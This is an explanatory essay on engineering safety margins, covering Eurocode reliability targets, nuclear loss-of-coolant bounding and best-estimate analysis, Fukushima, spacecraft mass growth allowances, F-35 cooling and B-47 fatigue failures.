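Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, checked how close the European rules come to their reliability target. They modelled 810 design situations with the standard factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable loads. EN 1990 lets countries choose between three ways to combine loads. The first applies the full factors to all loads at once and gave an average reliability index of 3.74. The other two let designers reduce or leave out some of the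 loads in each of two checks and use the worse result. Their averages were 3.51 and 3.48.

The spread is more worrying than the averages. Under the first option, the reliability index ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to about 1 in 290,000 for structures that all comply with the same code. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports averages that generally exceed the target, but also a large spread and a non-negligible share of designs below the target. The averages evidently depend on the model, but both studies found a large spread.

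Much of the spread arises because snow, wind and the weight of people and furniture all have the same factor, although they are not equally predictable. Köhler and colleagues calculated the factors that would bring designs closest to the target:

| Load | Current factor | Recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| People, furniture and other imposed loads | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
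| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |

These would cut the standard deviation of the index from 0.46 to 0.24. The second generation of Eurocodes, which is now replacing the first, nevertheless keeps 1.35 and 1.5. Formichi quotes the reasons from *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, a technical report by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre: the theory behind the new factors was open to question, the existing ones had no record of unsatisfactory performance, and such a large change could be expensive. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion as ongoing.

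The decision was cautious but defensible, because the calculated factors are only as reliable as their assumptions about snow and wind, whereas the old factors have been in use for about 20 years without evident trouble. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because failures are so rare that even a real difference would be hard to detect. An index of 3.48 implies about 2.7 times the failure probability of 3.74, yet Köhler and colleagues know of no reports that the choice of option has led to more failures.

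### Why the probabilities are notional

An index of 3.8 corresponds to a failure probability of about one in 14,000 over 50 years. Engineers generally advise against reading this as a prediction of how many structures will fail, and call the probability "nominal" or "notional". Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* that these words are a reminder that the number depends on a particular model and the available observations.

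Calculated failure probabilities differ from actual failure rates partly because the calculations leave out gross errors, such as a wrong drawing or a missing bolt. JCSS's *Annex D* lists gross errors among the main reasons for the difference. The JCSS targets apply to structures as designed, not as built. EN 1990 also makes no allowance for gross errors and relies on checking and supervision to prevent them. Verderaime's NASA paper *Structural Deterministic Safety Factors Selection Criteria and Verification* (1992) attributes most failures to incomplete analysis and poor reasoning that engineers could have avoided.

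The other reason is that the result depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning the very high loads and very low strengths that engineers rarely observe. The safer the structure, the more its calculated failure probability depends on the assumed shape of the tail. A Gumbel distribution, which engineers often use for the highest wind or snow load in a period, has a longer upper tail than a bell curve. If the loads on Structures A and B follow a Gumbel distribution and everything else stays the same, including the means and standard deviations, Structure A's failure probability rises from 2.3% to about 3.5%, while Structure B's rises more than 40-fold, from 0.003% to about 0.15%.

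There is rarely enough data to show which distribution shape is correct. JCSS notes that reducing this uncertainty substantially would take an unrealistic amount of data, and that conditions may change before it can be collected. It therefore standardises the distributions, so that different engineers at least get comparable answers. As a result, the index works well for comparing two designs under the same assumptions, but poorly for comparing numbers from codes that use different ones.

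JCSS considers three ways to interpret calculated failure probabilities. It rules out treating them as observable failure rates, because the data are too scarce. A second option is to treat the calculation as a formal procedure in which only the comparison with past designs matters, so a code with larger standard deviations and a correspondingly higher permitted failure probability would be just as good. JCSS sees advantages in this but finds it hard to maintain, because engineers want to update the numbers with new data and use them in decisions. It settles on a Bayesian interpretation, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief based on the available evidence. Such probabilities can be wrong in any single case, but should be about right on average if the experts behind them are not consistently too optimistic or pessimistic.

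### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

Some advocates of probabilistic design wanted to abandon the traditional safety factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that because load and resistance both vary, their ratio also has a distribution, and a single value can only indicate its middle. On this view, the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety.

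Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. They think probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but that most applications are too uncertain for it to produce an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, had already argued that safe design has to deal with such dangers as well as reduce the estimated probability of injury. Möller and Hansson (2008) extended the argument to other principles, such as fail-safe design, which they think reduce uncertainty as well as calculated risk.

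JCSS argues that a lack of data is no reason to return to fixed factors, because judgement is inevitable either way and a Bayesian analysis makes it explicit and limits its influence. This seems right, if incomplete. An engineer who chooses a factor of 1.5 without statistics is still guessing how much the load varies, but nobody else can see or correct the guess.

However, Doorn and Hansson don't propose abandoning probabilities, and the reply doesn't address their main concern. If nobody has thought of a failure mechanism, nobody can estimate its probability, however explicit they are about their judgements. Extra strength may still help against such a mechanism. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, accepts that the Bayesian approach should in principle cover every uncertainty, but notes that engineers in practice also use quality assurance and design for robustness.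 EN 1990 now explicitly requires robustness, so that an unforeseen event should not cause disproportionate damage.

Isaac Elishakoff considers positions between the two camps in *Safety Factors and Reliability: Friends or Foes?*. He proposes a non-probabilistic safety factor and also discusses estimates that do not depend on the shape of the distributions. Such estimates would remove the problem of unknown tails, but they can require much larger margins. If you know only the mean and standard deviation of the difference between resistance and load, Cantelli's inequality guarantees that the failure probability is at most 1 ÷ (1 + β²). For structure B that is about 6%, compared with 0.003% under the bell curve. To guarantee 1 in 14,000, an engineer would need an index of about 118. Almost all of the safety implied by an index of 3.8 therefore comes from assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

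Part of the dispute disappears if safety factors and probabilities serve different purposes. Clausen and Cantwell regard safety factor rules as methods for making decisions, not criteria for judging whether a decision is right. Modern codes fit this description quite well. Committees use probabilities to choose the factors, designers use the factors to size beams, and separate rules on checking and robustness cover some of what the probabilities leave out. Doorn and Hansson's conclusion is more convincing, and it is close to what engineers do.

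### The conditions a reliability target needs

The structures and loads have to come from a stable population. Engineers estimate the variation in steel from past batches and in snow from past winters, and these estimates are useful only if future batches and winters are similar. Where floods are getting worse, for example, the distribution of loads is changing, so past records are less useful.

Engineers also need data on how much load and resistance vary, in the same units, and on the errors in their own calculations. With little data they can still calculate a reliability index, but it will mostly reflect the distributions they assumed. JCSS recommends a lower reliability class when the standard deviation of a load or resistance is more than 40% of its mean, because such large uncertainty makes the usual class too expensive to reach.

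Someone with the authority to do so has to decide what failure rate is tolerable. NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, says that the people who write structural codes must answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" on behalf of society. In Europe national authorities set the target, and in the United States Ellingwood's proposals had to go through public review and a committee ballot. Calibration made the decision easier because the committees could point to many existing buildings whose safety people already accepted. Without such a record, they would have to justify the target directly by weighing the harm from failure against the cost of preventing it. JCSS recommends a full analysis of this kind when construction and failure together would cost more than ten times as much as construction alone and the losses would also be large in absolute terms. It adds that the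 analysis might conclude that the structure should not be built.

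## Conservative bounding in nuclear safety analysis

Reactor designers use a method called conservative bounding because they lack the long service record that building codes draw on. The world has only a few hundred power reactors, and meltdowns are too harmful for designers to learn by trial and error. Engineers choose a set of accidents that the plant must survive, known as design-basis accidents, assume unfavourable conditions, and calculate the result. The result has to stay below a limit, which is supposed to lie below the point of damage. A plant that passes should also survive milder accidents of the same kind, and the engineers don't need to know exactly how likely any of them are.

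The classic example is the loss-of-coolant accident, in which water escapes from a broken pipe faster than the normal supply can replace it. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46) requires US plants to analyse breaks of many sizes and locations, up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system, with water pouring from both ends. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing "decay heat", which will destroy the fuel unless emergency pumps bring in more water.

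### The limits

The fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside thin zirconium alloy tubes called cladding. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, giving off hydrogen and more heat and turning the metal into brittle oxide.

Under 10 CFR 50.46, the calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C), and oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. Total hydrogen must not exceed 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the emergency cooling system must be able to keep the core's temperature low for as long as the decay heat lasts.

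The requirement about shape explains the first two numbers, the limits on temperature and oxidation. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) describes them as surrogates for keeping the core coolable. If the tubes become brittle and shatter, debris can block the flow of water. It is hard to calculate whether a damaged core will remain coolable, so analysts calculate temperature and oxidation instead.

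### Pessimism by regulation

When the US rule appeared in 1974, it allowed only one calculation method, set out in *Appendix K to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts about 40 required and acceptable features in this appendix, many of them deliberately pessimistic.

Analysts assume that the reactor has been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, in case the instruments read low, and that its fuel is at the age that gives the highest temperature. They take the decay heat of the fission products from a 1971 draft standard and multiply it by 1.2. Decay heat is proportional to power, so the two factors together raise it by about 22%. They also assume that the most damaging single failure of emergency equipment has happened, and that there is always enough steam to react with the hot metal.

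As the accident unfolds in a pressurised-water reactor, analysts must also count as lost any emergency water that arrives while steam is still sweeping it out of the vessel. Once part of a fuel rod has dried out, they may not assume that water wets it again before the core starts to refill, even if their calculation shows that it would. If the water then rises by less than an inch per second, they must assume that only steam cools the rods.

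The origins of some of these numbers are as obscure as that of the 1.5 safety factor for aircraft. *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models*, a letter from the industry trade association NEI, quotes an NRC statement that the 1974 record does not appear to document the basis for assuming an extra 2% of power. A later amendment lets plants with sufficiently accurate instruments assume less than 2%. In *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models"*, Travers (2000) expected this change to allow small increases in power.

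The worst case is often not obvious. The fastest leak may not be the most dangerous, so Appendix K requires analysts to try at least three leak rates, and to keep trying lower ones if those make the cladding hotter. They must assume that the main pumps have seized if that gives the highest temperature, and otherwise that the pumps spin freely. Which assumption is pessimistic can also depend on the purpose of the analysis. An engineer checking whether the surrounding building will burst should assume a high air pressure inside it, but low pressure slows the refilling of the core, so the cooling analysis has to assume that every system for reducing pressure works.

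### Where the margin sits

Suppose that a realistic calculation for an imaginary plant gives a peak cladding temperature of 1,600 °F, and the Appendix K calculation gives 2,100 °F. The plant then has three layers of margin:

| Layer | Range | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic assumptions | 1,600 to 2,100 °F | 500 °F, but an Appendix K analysis does not reveal it |
| Distance to the limit | 2,100 to 2,200 °F | 100 °F, visible to the owner and the regulator |
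| Distance from the limit to an uncoolable core | 2,200 °F upwards | Uncertain |

The comparison with the rule shows only the 100 °F in the middle, which the regulations protect with a reporting requirement. If an owner changes the calculation or finds an error in it, and the peak temperature moves by more than 50 °F, the owner has 30 days to report it and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The same applies to smaller changes once their absolute sizes add up to more than 50 °F, so errors of +30 °F and −30 °F count as 60 °F.

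The hidden 500 °F is also useful because it can cover mistakes that nobody intended it to cover. For example, the Dougall-Rohsenow heat transfer formula turned out to be too optimistic under some conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations bars new models from using it under those conditions, but models that the regulator approved before October 1988 may keep it until other changes reduce their overall conservatism, which the rule defines as lowering the calculated peak temperature by at least 50 °F. The regulator relied on pessimism elsewhere in the calculation to make up for a known error. This is reasonable as long as somebody keeps track of it. If an owner removed the other pessimistic assumptions one by one, each change might look harmless, but the error would eventually matter.

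### Best estimate plus uncertainty

In 1988 the NRC added a second option, citing the considerable research on these accidents since 1974 (NRC, 1988). Analysts may now use a realistic model if they compare it with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show a "high level of probability" that the plant will stay within the limits. The industry calls this "best estimate plus uncertainty". Analysts may still use Appendix K instead.

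In practice, "high probability" has come to mean 95%. In *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, Joucla and Probst (2006) describe a test in which the 95th percentile of the results, estimated with high confidence, must meet the criteria. In *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, Kloos and Pointner (2016) give a similar criterion for a limit of 1,200 °C.

Analysts can estimate the 95th percentile by running the model thousands of times, choosing the uncertain inputs at random each time. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, this was historically impractical with the complex programs that simulate a loss of coolant. Analysts therefore turned to a 1941 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks that requires only 59 runs.

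The derivation is short. By definition, each random run has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 59 fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The chance that at least one exceeds it is therefore

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95.2%

With 59 runs, analysts can be slightly more than 95% confident that the highest result is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. With 58 runs the confidence would be 94.9%, so the rule uses 59. If the highest result is below 2,200 °F, the plant passes the temperature test.

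The rule works for any number of uncertain inputs and any continuous distribution of results. This is an advantage over a reliability index, which depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tails. But the rule avoids this dependence only because it concerns a fairly common event, one in 20. The same reasoning requires 299 runs for the 99th percentile and almost 3,000 for the 99.9th.

A small sample also makes the answer imprecise. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) tested the rule on a bell curve whose 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The rule gave 2.313, about 41% too high. If temperatures in the imaginary plant had a mean of 1,600 °F and a standard deviation of 150 °F, the true 95th percentile would be about 1,850 °F, and the highest of 59 runs would average about 1,950 °F.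 Analysts can get closer by doing more runs and using a lower-ranked result, such as the second highest of 93. Hessling (2016) criticises both the method's variance and its bias in the title *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*.

The plant's visible margin would rise from 100 °F to about 250 °F under the new method, although the plant itself had not changed. The added margin below the limit had previously been hidden in pessimistic assumptions, and the owner could now ask to use it.

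### What 59 runs leave out

The 95% confidence accounts only for chance in the random sampling of inputs. If the model leaves out a physical process, or analysts choose too narrow a range for an input, all 59 runs share the error, and adding more runs would not correct it.

Analysts also have to commit to a sample in advance. If the true 95th percentile is just above the limit, the plant will wrongly pass a set of 59 runs about 5% of the time. An analyst who repeated the exercise with new random numbers, without disclosing it, would have about an even chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts.

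An analysis needs more runs when it has to bound several quantities at once. *Sequential embedding statistical analysis for multidimensional tolerance limits* describes analyses that must bound peak temperature, local oxidation and oxidation across the core. If the three varied independently, 59 runs would bound the 95th percentile of all three only about 86% of the time. A common extension of Wilks's method uses 124 runs to bound 95% of outcomes on all three together.

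The limit itself can also be wrong, and a more careful simulation will not reveal this. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new criteria because research had found additional ways for cladding to become brittle during a loss of coolant. In July 2026, federal regulations still contained the 2,200 °F and 17% limits. The industry also wants to keep fuel in reactors for longer, and such fuel may fragment and escape from burst cladding. Staying below a temperature limit is less convincing evidence that the core can be cooled if the fuel can fail in a way the limit was not designed to cover.

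People outside the NRC have challenged the limits in different ways. Mark Leyse cited experiments on bundles of fuel rods in two petitions, which the NRC rejected in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*. Ralph Meyer asked the NRC to drop the temperature and oxidation criteria altogether in a petition it received in 2022.

Best-estimate analysis is better for understanding an accident because it shows which uncertainties matter and how much margin there is. But it covers only the uncertainties analysts include, whereas a crude bounding calculation sometimes has enough extra margin to cover one they missed. A plant owner who switches from bounding to best-estimate analysis should therefore not treat all of the newly visible margin as spare.

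### Fukushima and the cliff edge

Some systems get worse gradually as conditions worsen, but others have a cliff edge, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in consequences. A flood just below the top of a sea wall may do no harm, while one slightly higher fills the buildings behind it.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan caused a tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant was designed for tsunami waves of 5.7 metres, but the actual waves were more than 14 metres high, according to the Journal's report on the findings of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Even the aircraft factor of 1.5 would have raised the design height to only about 8.6 metres. The ground around the four worst-affected reactors was about 10 metres above the sea. A tsunami below that height could damage pumps on the shore, while a higher one could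 reach the emergency generators and electrical panels inside the buildings. The earthquake had already cut off power from the grid, and three reactors melted down. IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* calls it the worst accident at a nuclear power plant since Chernobyl.

A loss-of-coolant analysis may assume that the largest pipe has broken and that one piece of emergency equipment has failed, but it still relies on the rest of the equipment. These pessimistic assumptions were of little help at Fukushima, where a single cause, the tsunami, disabled most of that equipment. An IAEA mission in 2011 found that the plant's design had considered tsunamis but included too few separate layers of protection against them (defence in depth).

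According to International Business Times, the IAEA found that the plant's owner, TEPCO, took no interim measures when estimates of tsunami height increased, and that the regulator did not require any. Once a plant has passed its checks, it is easy to treat its design-basis tsunami height as settled.

After the accident, the European Union put its reactors through "stress tests" to assess how far each plant was from its cliff edges, the points at which slightly worse conditions would cause much greater damage. Operators had to consider earthquakes and floods beyond the design basis and estimate the level at which severe fuel damage would become unavoidable. They also had to assume that protective systems failed one after another, however unlikely that was, and estimate how long the plant would last without outside help. For example, a plant might cope with a loss of all mains and generator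 power until its batteries ran out, then deteriorate quickly. An ordinary design-basis check would show only that the plant could withstand the specified flood. The stress test showed whether another metre of water would cause minor problems or severe damage, which helps engineers decide where a higher wall or a generator on a hill would help most.

### When a bounding analysis can be trusted

Any accident missing from the list must be either milder than one on it or too unlikely to matter, and no calculation can prove this. In the United States, the original design-basis events did not include total loss of AC power or failure of the reactor to shut down automatically. The NRC added requirements for both later, partly because of operating experience. The IAEA found a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident as bad as Fukushima was "simply unthinkable" (NucNet, *Japan thought major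 nuclear accident was simply unthinkable says IAEA Fukushima report*).

The US list may soon become shorter for some plants. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, issued in July 2026, proposes sorting events into "design basis" and "beyond design basis", with draft guidance that uses the expected frequency of the initiating event. Rarer events would get less conservative analysis, and plants could stop considering some that they judge not credible. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman saying the wider proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that he hopes to have a final version before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

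The proposal has merit, since every list has to stop somewhere and analyzing absurd accidents takes effort away from plausible ones. But it makes the analysis depend on estimates of how often rare events happen, which bounding was partly meant to avoid. Those estimates are least reliable for the events that would be dropped from the list.

The worst case also needs a physical justification. This is fairly easy for a broken pipe, because a pipe cannot open wider than a complete break, and experiments can check how the fuel heats up afterwards. A tsunami has no such obvious upper limit, and even the "maximum" floods that dam engineers use depend on judgement. If engineers choose the worst case because it is the largest event on record, or the largest one the plant can handle, the calculation may start from too small a wave, even if every later step is pessimistic.

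## Mass and power growth allowances in aircraft and spacecraft

A spacecraft usually weighs more at launch than engineers first estimated, because they thicken panels, lengthen cables and add equipment that the first design left out. The rocket, however, can lift only a limited mass. A growth allowance is mass or power that engineers add to an early estimate because they expect the design to need it. A factor of safety instead covers overloads that may never happen.

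### From basic mass to allowable mass

The main American standard for controlling spacecraft mass is AIAA S-120A, from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) follow its definitions. Basic mass is the current estimate for the design as it stands. The growth allowance is the increase engineers expect, given how unfinished each part is, and adding it to the basic mass gives the predicted mass. Allowable mass is the limit, typically what the rocket can lift. The margin is what remains:

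margin = allowable mass − predicted mass

margin (%) = margin ÷ basic mass × 100

These figures cover only dry mass, which excludes fuel. *Satellite Mass Growth* (MacKenzie and Burgess, 2016) explains that some customers also hold a separate reserve for changes beyond the original scope.

Goddard divides the power margin by the power available, so a spacecraft that can supply 1,000 watts and needs 800 has a margin of 20%. If engineers calculated it the way they calculate mass margin, by dividing by the amount needed, the same 200 watts would be a 25% margin.

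A growth allowance is also different from measurement error. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for ANSI/AIAA S-120A-2015, Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2018), the US Air Force's version of the standard, warns against confusing the two. Errors can be positive or negative, so errors in different parts tend to cancel out, whereas allowances are never negative and engineers add them up across all the parts.

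At Goddard, the engineer responsible for each part sets its allowance, and managers may not impose a percentage. The allowance depends on the type of hardware and how far the design has progressed. For parts whose mass was still an estimate, the 2006 edition of the AIAA standard recommended 25% for structures, 20% for electronics heavier than 15 kg and 60% for wiring. A 100 kg frame, a 20 kg electronics box and 10 kg of wiring would therefore have allowances of 25, 4 and 6 kg, which total 35 kg, or 27% of their basic mass.

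The allowance shrinks as engineers finish the drawings and build the parts. The Air Force recommends more than 15% for the whole spacecraft when development starts. The recommendation falls to 12% at the preliminary design review, which checks that the design is ready for detailed work, and 7% at the critical design review, which comes before manufacturing. The final design needs no allowance.

### A 1,000 kg spacecraft uses up its margin

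Imagine a spacecraft with a basic mass of 1,000 kg, a growth allowance of 15% and a rocket that can lift 1,300 kg. Its predicted mass is 1,150 kg, which leaves a margin of 150 kg. The design then grows faster than engineers expected:

| | Start | Preliminary design review | Critical design review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mass | 1,000 kg | 1,100 kg | 1,220 kg |
| Growth allowance | 150 kg (15%) | 110 kg (10%) | 61 kg (5%) |
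| Predicted mass | 1,150 kg | 1,210 kg | 1,281 kg |
| Margin | 150 kg (15%) | 90 kg (8.2%) | 19 kg (1.6%) |
| Margin Goddard requires | Over 15% | Over 10% | Over 5% |
| Air Force grade for allowance plus margin | Yellow | Yellow | Red |

The project starts with about the margin Goddard requires, which is slightly more than 15%. By the preliminary design review, the margin has fallen to 8.2%, which should trigger action. The basic mass is 1,100 kg, still less than the 1,150 kg that engineers had predicted for the finished spacecraft, but the design is only partly complete and they expect it to gain another 110 kg.

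The team can still lighten parts, drop an instrument or look for a bigger rocket. By the critical design review, the team has 19 kg left and would have to remove mass from detailed designs, which was very expensive on Apollo and the Shuttle.

Goddard's required mass margin falls to 2% when engineers start assembling the spacecraft, and then to zero. Its required power margin starts at 25% in the earliest studies and falls only to 5%, which has to cover surprises in flight.

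### How much spacecraft actually grow

*An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs* (Freaner, Bitten and colleagues, 2008) covers ten NASA missions from the start of preliminary design to launch. On average, their mass grew by 43% (standard deviation 19 percentage points) and their power by 42% (standard deviation 38 percentage points). The usual industry guideline was to hold a 30% reserve for growth in each.

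If mass growth follows a bell curve with that average and spread, a 30% reserve is enough for only about one mission in four. Covering nine in ten would take a reserve of about 67%. Ten missions are a small sample, and Freaner and colleagues put the true average between 33% and 53%, but even the low end is above the guideline. If the imaginary spacecraft's mass grew at the average rate, it would weigh 1,190 kg at the preliminary design review and 1,310 kg at the critical design review, when it would already be too heavy for its rocket.

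Growth can be much larger when engineers measure it from the first concept. In 1997, a NASA science team proposed STEREO, a pair of spacecraft to study eruptions from the Sun, with a fuelled mass of 211 kg each. At launch, each spacecraft weighed 630 kg and needed more than three times the planned power. NASA had moved them from a Taurus rocket to a larger Delta II.

Individual parts vary even more than whole spacecraft. Plumer and Elliott (2013), in *Probabilistic Mass Growth Uncertainties*, studied 46 NASA instruments and found average growth of 38% between the first review and launch. The middle half of the instruments grew by between 3% and 59%, while one shrank by 64% and another grew by 185%. Average growth to launch was 14% from the preliminary design review and 6% from the critical design review. Plumer and Elliott fitted a curve to the averages:

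average growth still to come ≈ 40% × e^(−2.19x)

Here x is the maturity of the design, which they set at 0 for the first review, 0.6 for the preliminary design review, 0.8 for the critical design review and 1 for launch. Between reviews, an engineer can use the curve to estimate the remaining growth. The curve is less useful near the end, because it predicts another 4.5% of growth at launch, when none remains.

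MacKenzie and Burgess compared the AIAA allowances with 21 contracts for US military and intelligence satellites. They built a statistical model from several hundred parts, and some of its results for completely new designs are below:

| Type of part | AIAA allowance (2006) | Growth, follow-on contracts | Growth, competed contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics up to 5 kg | 30% | 36% | 69% |
| Electronics over 15 kg | 20% | 20% | 36% |
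| Structures and mechanisms | 25% | 46% | 89% |
| Solar arrays | 30% | 43% | 82% |
| Wiring | 60% | 43% | 82% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard, because its allowance covers only growth within the original requirements, while the satellites' growth includes mass from requirements that customers refined or added later. But the rocket has to lift the extra mass whatever its cause, and MacKenzie and Burgess also found that the standard's additional 15% margin was too small for the worst cases.

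The timing of the allowance was more cautious than its size. In a separate set of 15 programmes, about half of the growth was still to come at the preliminary design review and a quarter at the critical design review. Under the AIAA schedule, 70% and 40% of the reserve remained at those reviews.

Parts grew about twice as much when companies had competed for the work as they did on follow-on contracts. MacKenzie and Burgess suggest that follow-on contractors knew the hardware better and had less reason to bid aggressively. Freaner and colleagues also suspect that competition makes early designs optimistic. Some recorded growth is therefore probably a correction to a low first estimate. A percentage allowance handles this badly, because it adds fewer kilograms when the estimate is too low.

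Planning to reuse old designs limits mass growth less than one might hope. The Air Force lets a project start with a margin of 8% instead of 15% if more than half of its mass comes from unchanged earlier designs. However, MacKenzie and Burgess looked at 181 units that contractors had planned to reuse without new design, and found that contractors changed most of them and that most of the changed units got heavier.

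### Who gets to use the margin

One objection to generous margins is that people will use them. If every team knows the project has 150 kg to spare, each has a reason to ask for some of it. A larger margin could then lead to a heavier spacecraft, and mass growth on past projects would partly reflect how much margin their teams had.

The growth studies can't settle this, because they don't separate necessary additions from optional ones. But Freaner's missions grew by 43% on average against a guideline of 30%, so they did more than use up the allowance. Cutting the margin would also leave less room for unavoidable growth.

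Goddard controls who can use the mass margin. Each team has a mass limit. If its predicted mass exceeds the limit, the team has to tell the project and start fixing the problem. The extra margin for "unknown unknowns" belongs to the mission as a whole, which keeps the total margin small.

Sharing a pool of margin can save a lot of mass. Suppose ten teams each face independent, unexpected mass changes with a standard deviation of 10 kg. If each team held its own margin of two standard deviations, the margins would total 200 kg. A shared pool that covers two standard deviations of the combined change needs only about 63 kg, because the teams are unlikely to all exceed their estimates by a lot at once. The pool could run out if one cause, such as stronger vibration from the rocket, made every team's parts heavier.

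Managers can also watch for unusual growth. Karajeh (2020), in *Use of Mass Growth Allowance to Dynamically Manage Mass Risk*, proposes a feedback system with upper and lower bounds that change during a project. If the customer has a separate reserve, new requests don't use up the mass that engineers need to finish what they have already promised.

### The F-35's cooling

Aircraft often keep growing after they enter service. Later versions of the B-47 bomber were heavier than the first, and the F-35 fighter has gained electronics that give off more heat than its cooling system was designed to handle.

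That system uses compressed air from the engine. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, specified early how much air pressure it needed, and Pratt & Whitney built an engine that met the specification. In 2008 Lockheed discovered it needed more. It asked for a change to the engine in 2013, but programme officials decided it was too late and accepted more maintenance and a shorter engine life. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), states that the cooling problems have added $38 billion to the programme's estimated lifetime cost, largely through engine wear.

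Aviation Week's *An Insider’s View Of Options To Fix The F-35’s Cooling Crisis* gives the aircraft's original cooling requirement as 14 kilowatts (kW). The Block 3F version needed up to 32 kW. The Block 4 upgrade raises this to as much as 47 kW, and equipment planned for the 2030s could require at least 62 kW. A 30% growth allowance on the original figure would have provided only about 18 kW.

A typical allowance could not have covered even the first increase, which came mainly from a failure to work out what the aircraft needed. The later increases came from new equipment. The Block 4 plan grew from 66 new capabilities in 2016 to 80 in 2021, and officials told GAO that Lockheed had not expected to need more cooling when it proposed the upgrade.

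The F-35 could keep flying despite a shortage of cooling because its engine was able to supply more air than planned, but this shortened the engine's life. The programme office told Defense Daily that the air and power taken from the engine were nearly double the specification and that engines were not lasting as long as they should between overhauls.

GAO returned to the problem in a September 2025 report, also called *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. The programme expects to start producing an improved engine core in 2031 and an improved cooling system in 2033. New equipment will need the extra cooling in 2033, leaving little or no time for delays. Wolfe (2026) reports in *F-35 Program And Lockheed Martin To Finish F-35 PTMS Analysis Soon* that the programme is studying a requirement of 62 to 80 kW and should finish the study by the end of 2026.

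Lockheed wants as large an increase as possible in the F-35's cooling and power margin, according to Aviation Week's *Lockheed Aiming For Maximum ‘Margin’ For F-35 Cooling, Power*. This is understandable after two decades of underestimates, but officials told GAO that a completely new cooling system would probably cost more and take longer than upgrading the current one.

### What a growth allowance depends on

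Growth is easiest to manage when every addition is measured in the same unit. A kilogram of wiring and a kilogram of telescope take up the same amount of a rocket's capacity, so engineers can add them and compare the total with a single limit. On the F-35, by contrast, the engine met its air pressure requirement while the aircraft still had too little cooling, which is measured in kilowatts.

Engineers also need records from similar projects, with measurements taken at the same stages. For years NASA did not keep these records properly. According to Freaner and colleagues, staff moved to other jobs after a launch and development data were lost or thrown away, until the agency began collecting them systematically in the early 2000s. NASA's *Reliable Method to Reason About Mass Growth* (2020) recommended expanding a shared database of mass growth and estimated that a follow-up could add about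 40 spacecraft.

New kinds of hardware have no such record. NASA's sizing tool for a nuclear reactor on the Moon or Mars adds a flat 20% to its mass estimates. Charoenboonvivat's *Preliminary Framework for Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation* proposes a range of probabilities instead. This would show the uncertainty, but the range would still depend on assumptions about a machine that nobody has put into service.

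Someone also has to check each addition and be able to refuse it. The Aerospace Corporation's *Mass Properties* calls for evidence at each major review that a contractor's growth allowances match the maturity of its design. In the F-35 programme, a formal board reconsidered the contents of Block 4 almost every year, but demand for cooling still outgrew supply. A board can control growth only if every proposal includes its cooling demand and the board compares the total with what the aircraft can provide.

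## Crack growth, inspection intervals and proof tests

Like the F-35, the B-47 bomber had to do more than its designers had planned for. The first model weighed 125,000 pounds and the later B-47E weighed 206,700, according to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*, part of a handbook for aircraft designers. In late 1957 crews also began flying the B-47 extensively at low altitude, where the air is rougher, and practising "toss bombing", in which the pilot pulls up sharply to throw a nuclear bomb in an arc.

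On 13 March 1958 two B-47s broke up in flight in separate accidents. Three more broke up during the investigation, and all five had flown fewer than 2,500 hours. The B-47 had passed a strength test in 1950, but its designers had assumed that only an overload could break it, as the Air Force engineer John Lincoln recounts in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (2000). The Air Force blamed one loss on overload and the other four on fatigue.

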